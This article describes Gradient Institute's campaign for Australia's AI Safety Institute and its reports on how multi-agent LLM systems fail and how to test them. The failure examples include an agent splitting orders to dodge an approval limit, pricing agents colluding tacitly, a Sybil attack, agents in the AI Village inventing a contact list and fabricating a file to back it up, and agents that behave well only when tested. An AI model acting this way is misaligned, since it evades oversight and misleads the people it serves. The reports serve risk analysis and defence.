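The Commission made two changes that brought it slightly closer to Gradient Institute's position, though it did not attribute them to anyone. In August it would have allowed AI-specific rules only where existing law could not be adapted and neutral rules were "not feasible". In December it also allowed them where neutral rules were feasible but "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". The second change was that it expected the Australian AI Safety Institute, a newly announced government body, to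 help agencies find the gaps.

### The campaign and the decision

The government had announced that body on 25 November 2025. In its *2025 Impact Report*, Gradient Institute says it had made a "sustained case" for one since July 2023, through four submissions to the Treasury, the Department and the Commission, a paper written with Good Ancestors, and a joint presentation to the Department in Canberra. The request changed over that time. The July 2023 submission asked for an expert body with possible powers over frontier models. Caetano and Simpson-Young later asked only for an international body, and the September 2025 reply then made a research body the priority.

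The institute acknowledges that many others contributed. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made an economic case to the Treasury in January 2025, arguing that a safety institute would reassure a worried public, which would speed up the adoption of safe AI and help Australia win a share of the market for testing and certifying it. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) credits calls from the country's AI safety community going back to 2023. Startup Daily reports that the Business Council of Australia and the Tech Policy Design Institute also backed the idea.

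In Ayres (2025), *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said they were delivering a commitment Australia had made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and did not credit any campaigner. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) describes the 2024 commitment a little differently, as one to join an international network of AI safety institutes, and notes that Britain, the United States and Japan already had their own.

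If the government committed itself in May 2024, the later campaign can't have caused that decision. It may partly explain why ministers honoured the commitment 18 months later, and what they asked the body to do. The September 2025 reply probably had little effect on either, because it came only ten weeks before the announcement and Ayres said officials had been working on the design for some months. Gradient Institute's more modest claim that it "helped make the case" is plausible, but its submissions don't show that the government would have acted differently without them.

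### The new body's remit

Gradient Institute calls the new body's scope "closely aligned" with what it had proposed. The table compares its requests with what ministers announced.

| | Requested in July 2023 | Requested in September 2025 | Announced in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Follow the technology and advise government | Research AI's capabilities, safety and effects on society | Test and monitor models; publish research |
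| Help for regulators | Lend them technical expertise | Assist with regulatory action and reform | Work directly with them; advise where law needs updating |
| Rules for developers | Create and possibly enforce them | Inform them | Help ensure that companies comply with existing law |
| Wider policy | Advise on public safety | Inform industrial policy as well | Coordinate action on risks across government |

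The institute matches the 2025 request well but the 2023 one poorly. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law" but announced no power to demand access to a model or block its release. Since Australia imports much of its AI, the institute will presumably need foreign developers' cooperation to test anything they have not yet released.

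Charlton defended this emphasis on expertise by saying that any rules made now would "unquestionably be out of date" within six to twelve months. His argument resembles the institute's point about unpredictable change, but it would count against ever making rules about AI, whereas the institute wanted research to prepare for them.

The body sits inside the Department. *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that by July 2026 it was operating under Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. That month Charlton told the AI Safety Forum, a conference at the University of Sydney, that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". He gave the body the tasks of testing new models, supporting regulators and agencies, and shaping the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. The body was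 working with Gradient Institute to study interacting AI agents, and with CSIRO to study how to make AI systems act in line with their users' values and goals.

Conroy said the body would address both immediate harms, especially to marginalised people, and risks from frontier models. Gradient Institute had separated the two in 2023, leaving immediate harms mostly to existing regulators. A small organisation that takes on both will often have to choose between them.

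### The budget, and the case against

Reported figures for the AI Safety Institute's budget differ slightly. Pulse+IT's *New AI safety institute to launch* (2025) reported that the government committed A$29.9 million. Gradient Institute rounds this to A$30 million over four years, while Weatherall gives A$29.4 million for the same period, or about A$7.4 million a year.

Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, questions whether that is enough. Speakers and participants at the forum strongly supported a much larger budget, although people who attend a conference on AI safety are likely to want more money spent on it. Singapore spends about A$11 million a year on its equivalent body and Canada about A$10 million. Canada has roughly one and a half times Australia's population, so the two countries spend about the same per person. Population explains much less of the gap with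 Britain, which allocated around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. If the new Australian body tries to test every major model itself, it will do only a fraction of what Britain can.

The best argument against having such a body at all is that it would duplicate work done elsewhere. The Commission thinks Australia should usually be a "regulation taker" that follows international standards, and one could argue the same for testing. If Britain publishes reliable results, Australia could use them and spend its own money elsewhere. Weatherall, who supports the body, lists other needs that could compete for funds, such as computing power for public-interest research and help for people who lack digital access. But British testers have little reason to study how a model would affect Australian welfare recipients or fit with Australian consumer law, and the Australian government needs people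 who understand foreign results well enough to act on them. The risk of duplication is therefore a reason for the body to test selectively and put more effort into advising regulators.

Good Ancestors surveyed 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025. They were enthusiastic about the body's work but warned that red tape could keep the best candidates from joining, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). This is a real risk because the unit sits inside a government department and has to compete with AI companies for staff.

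### Independence

The Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication was a report on AI agents that interact across organisations. It commissioned the report from Gradient Institute, which had argued for the creation of such a public body. In its *2025 Impact Report*, Gradient Institute had claimed some credit for the new body and said that it hoped to collaborate with it.

The institute had asked for a public expert body more than two years before the announcement, and the Department had already paid for its earlier report on interacting agents, so the institute was an obvious candidate to write the next report. The contract therefore doesn't show that the institute campaigned to win work. It also doesn't cast doubt on the report's findings, which other researchers can check.

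It does give the institute a financial interest in the new body's survival and budget, so its praise for the remit is more credible when people without that interest agree. Weatherall is only partly independent, because she was a contributing author of the institute's 2023 submission. Her budget comparisons can be judged separately from that connection, but her view that Australia needs the body is not wholly separate from the institute's.

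The Department is now the institute's client in several ways, since it also houses the National AI Centre, for which the institute helped write business guidance. This could make the institute slower to criticise the Department in public. The institute's September 2025 reply was directed at the Commission, a different agency, so it is not a good test of this.

Gradient Institute describes itself as working "at a deliberate distance from lobbying" and from the interests of the AI industry. It has no shareholders and sells no AI products, but it does campaign for policies. It also takes money from Google.org, even though the new body may need to test Google's models. The grants fund training for charities and public education about AI, not policy submissions. The institute has also criticised Google DeepMind, its funder's sister company, by name, including before the Bletchley Park summit.

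## Research on language models and interacting AI agents

Gradient Institute's own research on language models began in 2023 with two small projects on manipulation. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, supported a study of how "bad actors" could use the models to influence people individually. Gradient Institute's *Investigating Manipulative Applications of Generative AI* outlines three scenarios. In the first two, somebody uses a chatbot that poses as a helpful assistant, either to collect personal details or to promote a product or political view in terms chosen to suit each listener. In the third, somebody uses a model to mislead members of parliament about what their voters want. The institute planned to build interactive software that would show senior people in government and business the risk.

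According to Scoop, the technology studio Cadent paid for a PhD student to work under the institute's supervision for three months on the misuse of language models. It is unclear what either project produced. The page on the Minderoo project still describes the software as under development, and neither that page nor Gradient Institute's notice of Cadent's gift links to a paper.

### Six ways for agents to fail together

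The institute's later research has mostly concerned AI agents, which use a language model to plan and take actions toward a goal with limited supervision. Software around the model carries out each action and returns the result, and the model then plans the next step. A multi-agent system consists of several interacting agents, within one organisation or across several.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, July 2025) gives guidance on systems that a single organisation controls. The Department commissioned the report and, in its announcement, quoted Caetano on the premise: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

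There are two reasons for this. An agent often accepts another's output as correct and builds on it, so an error that would have stayed small can grow. Agents can also do harm together when each has followed its own instructions. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes and illustrate each with an invented case:

- **Cascading reliability failures.** One agent's error passes down a chain. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand.
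- **Inter-agent communication failures.** A message loses or changes its meaning. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements tells residents to resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes another blackout.
- **Monoculture collapse.** Agents with the same or similar underlying models fail on the same inputs. Five fraud-detection agents that share a base model all miss the same new scheme.
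- **Conformity bias.** Agents reinforce one another's errors in discussion. One agent on a planning panel argues for a social media campaign, the rest go along with it, and the panel never properly considers trade shows.
- **Deficient theory of mind.** An agent fails to allow for what other agents know or will do. After a forecast of a surge in demand for retro games consoles, one agent orders a huge stock while another raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell.
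- **Mixed motive dynamics.** Agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense. One agent has to keep products in stock and another has to save cash. When the cash agent requires executive approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

Only some of these cases support Caetano's claim directly. A forecasting agent that misreads a simple chart arguably wasn't safe to begin with. The two retail cases are better evidence, since each agent does its assigned job and the company still loses money. One such case is enough to show that safe agents don't guarantee a safe system. The cases are invented, though, so they can't show how often real systems fail.

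### What a vote is worth

More agents can also make a system more reliable, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, because a vote can outweigh one agent's mistake. Voting helps less when the agents make the same mistakes.

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the institute.) If their errors are independent, exactly two agents are wrong 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the agents always err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

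Agreement between agents also becomes less informative when their errors coincide. Unanimous agents are wrong in about one in 730 cases if their errors are independent, but in one in ten if their errors coincide completely, because they then always agree. An organisation that takes agreement as a sign of reliability will be most overconfident when it uses several copies of one model.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the 2025 report, cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by chance on any test with few possible answers, but the figure is still a reason to doubt that a second model provides an independent check.

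### How to test a system of agents

The 2025 advice on testing centres on validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure and whether its results justify the conclusions people draw from them. For example, a test that measured coordination by counting the messages in which agents express agreement would give high scores to agents that agree politely and then do incompatible things. A test can also measure the right quality in the wrong setting, since an agent that is greedy in a simple game may not be greedy in a real negotiation. Reid and colleagues also ask whether the test covers the relevant cases, whether its scores predict real outcomes, and what would happen if an organisation relied on it and it was wrong.

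The Department's introductory web page, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), misstates this point by attributing the six failure modes to "a lack of validity". Validity is a property of tests, and a poor test can hide a failure without causing it.

Since no single test is good enough, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more potential harm than the one before:

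1. Simple simulations probe how the agents interact.
2. The agents work under realistic constraints in a sandbox, cut off from the outside world.
3. A small pilot puts them to real use with extra controls and human supervision.
4. Full deployment follows, with continued monitoring.

If the results of one stage don't fit those of the last, the organisation should find out why before continuing. The pilot's results can also be misleading, because close supervision may hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less.

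Before deployment, testers rely mainly on simulation. The real agents act in a virtual environment over many rounds, because an agent's behaviour depends on earlier messages and events. Testers repeat each run, since the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. They can also reword the prompts, add agents or cut a communication channel. To allow for the gap between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of three, for instance, an organisation that saw failures in 2% of runs would plan for 6%. Choosing the factor requires judgment, and the method can't account for failures that never occur in the simulation, because their observed rate is zero.

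For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. In the factory case, a red team would feed the false figure of 105,000 units into a sandboxed copy of the system and add up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. The testers would then show the resulting plans to a supply chain manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the error. Reid and colleagues want red teams to be independent of the developers or to have incentives to find faults, since developers are under pressure to meet deadlines.

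These tests produce far more text than people can read, so a separate language model may have to search the agents' messages for misunderstandings. Testers should compare its judgments with those of human readers, and repeat the comparison whenever the system changes significantly. They also can't rely on an agent's account of its own reasoning, because it may not match the process that produced the action.

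Reid and colleagues focused on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones because they judged that most risks to organisations at the time came from agents that weren't capable enough. As a result, an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass the method's simulation and sandbox stages.

### When agents belong to different organisations

The 2025 method assumes that one organisation can inspect, change or stop every agent. That assumption fails when a company's agent deals with a supplier's or customer's agent. The August 2026 sequel, which the Australian AI Safety Institute commissioned, covers such cases. According to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, the sequel sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share.

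| Tier | Who governs the agents | Failures that become important | Examples of controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Misunderstandings; errors or private data that spread | Fixed formats for messages; a way to return to an earlier state | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | Conflict or collusion between agents with different incentives | Monitoring of all agents together; automatic halts | The participants, through their shared framework |
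| Open environments | No central authority | Manipulation of shared identity and reputation systems | Proof that a real person stands behind an identity | Mainly those who build and run the shared infrastructure |

Within each tier, Reid and colleagues trace how a condition of the deployment leads to a failure and then to harm, and they list controls that could prevent the failure or limit the damage. In one example, a company's chatbot asks a booking agent to arrange a contractor's flight. The agents exchange free text, and the request omits the departure airport and travel class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would prevent this, because the agent would find the empty fields and ask for the missing details. A log of what the agent inferred would help someone find the cause afterwards.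 The company can introduce both controls itself.

Good communication is no longer enough once agents represent different companies. Suppose one firm's pricing agent raises a price by a dollar and a competitor's agent matches the increase instead of undercutting it. If both continue, customers pay more, even though neither firm ordered its agent to collude and the agents never exchanged a message. Each firm's records may show nothing suspicious on their own, so somebody has to examine both. The Department's summary of the report, also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), suggests that participants share monitoring data and halt trading when suspicious patterns appear. But competitors who see each other's pricing data may find it easier to collude, so a neutral operator would probably have to hold the data.

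In open environments, an organisation may not know who controls the agent it is dealing with. In a Sybil attack, a single agent poses as many and builds a good reputation by having its false identities vouch for one another. The organisation can restrict its own agent to a few safe actions, which makes the agent less useful. Alternatively, it can let the agent deal only with others that meet the same voluntary standards, but this requires identity and reputation systems that are not yet widely available.

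Reid and colleagues describe entry into each tier as the organisation's choice, but they warn that a customer may send an agent to a service designed for people. An organisation can therefore end up dealing with agents it doesn't control without having decided to.

The 2026 report prescribes no particular controls and makes no policy recommendations. It leaves deployers to weigh the cost of each control against the potential harm, and it shows policymakers where no existing body can act. Reid and colleagues do rank fixed message formats among the most valuable technical investments, and they think every agent should have an identifiable person or organisation answerable for it. They do not say whether the law should require agent identities.

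The Department's summary says that none of the failure modes is entirely new, but a later heading contradicts this with "an entirely new set of risks". The full report is clearer. Organisations already know how to separate duties and keep audit trails, and they can extend those practices to agents, but they have no experience of workers who act faster than anyone can intervene, share one flaw across many identical copies, and have no reason to fear dismissal. This partly fits the Productivity Commission's view that few of AI's risks are wholly new. However, a regulator that reviews AI one use at a time could easily miss a failure that arises between two companies' agents.

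### The evidence behind the two reports

Both reports organise existing research into frameworks and present no new experiments. For the 2026 report, the institute also consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups.

One study they cite attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. Another found that models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tests that involved summarising meetings, even when explicitly told to protect it.

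The 2026 report also describes a real failure in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The group included models from different companies, which reduces the chance that agents start with the same error but doesn't necessarily stop them from adopting one another's errors.

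The consultations suggest that many of the dangers have yet to arise. As of mid-2026, businesses rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and most agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks and strict limits. Agents may still interact without anyone planning it. Gradient Institute's 2026 explainer *When single AI agents become a swarm* describes agents at AI companies that began working together without being told to.

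The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, had published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* earlier in 2025. That report classes failures as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. According to the announcement *New Report*, it also identifies seven risk factors and acknowledges that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. The foundation's report is broader than Gradient Institute's 2025 report, which cites it, and is written more for researchers than for companies. The institute's 2025 report gives companies more help with testing a system before they deploy it. The institute's 2026 report moves closer to the foundation's subject by covering agents with conflicting interests, and mainly adds an account of who can apply each control.

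Both of the institute's reports have been described as a "world first". In its *2025 Impact Report*, Gradient Institute calls the 2025 report the first to focus specifically on risk methods for multi-agent systems under a single organisation's governance. That may be true because the category is so narrow. The institute also shortens the claim to "World-first report on risk methodology for multi-agent AI systems", which is doubtful because Cemri and colleagues, whom the 2025 report cites, had already studied failures in such systems and explained how to check an automated judge against human readers. The Department calls the 2026 report, which it commissioned, a "world-first systematic technical framework". Neither the institute nor the Department supports its claim with a survey of earlier work.

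The 2025 report drew attention outside the institute. *Australian report warns of emerging risks in multi-agent AI* (Watson, 2025) covered it for the trade press, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *When your AI system has a crew of agents on board* drew on it and called it "world-leading". Gradient Institute says that major Australian organisations have used it for governance checklists, but doesn't name them. It also says that the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 refers to the work, and that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, cites it extensively in guidance on managing the risks of agents. The Berkeley citations are better evidence of outside interest, because the institute helped write and review the International AI Safety Report.

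### Hidden capabilities and joint tests

In 2023 the institute argued that a dangerous capability could go undetected in every test. It has since worked on this problem with Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Gradient Institute, they spent part of 2025 developing methods to identify a model's capabilities before they become visible. A reliable method would let a developer discover a capability without first finding a prompt that triggers it. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed the work and encouraged its publication, which Gradient Institute expected in 2026. No paper appears to have been published by early December, so outsiders can't yet judge how the methods work or how well they perform.

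Gradient Institute also took part in three testing exercises in 2025 with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. With Data61, the Department and the UK AI Security Institute, it helped develop ways to measure the cybersecurity capabilities of large models. Its account of this work describes methods but gives no scores for individual models.

In late 2026, ahead of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in Sydney, Gradient Institute advertised for collaborators and funders for three AI safety research programmes. Its plans for the year had included simulation platforms for testing the safety of agents. With such a platform, the institute could run the kind of tests that its 2025 report only describes.
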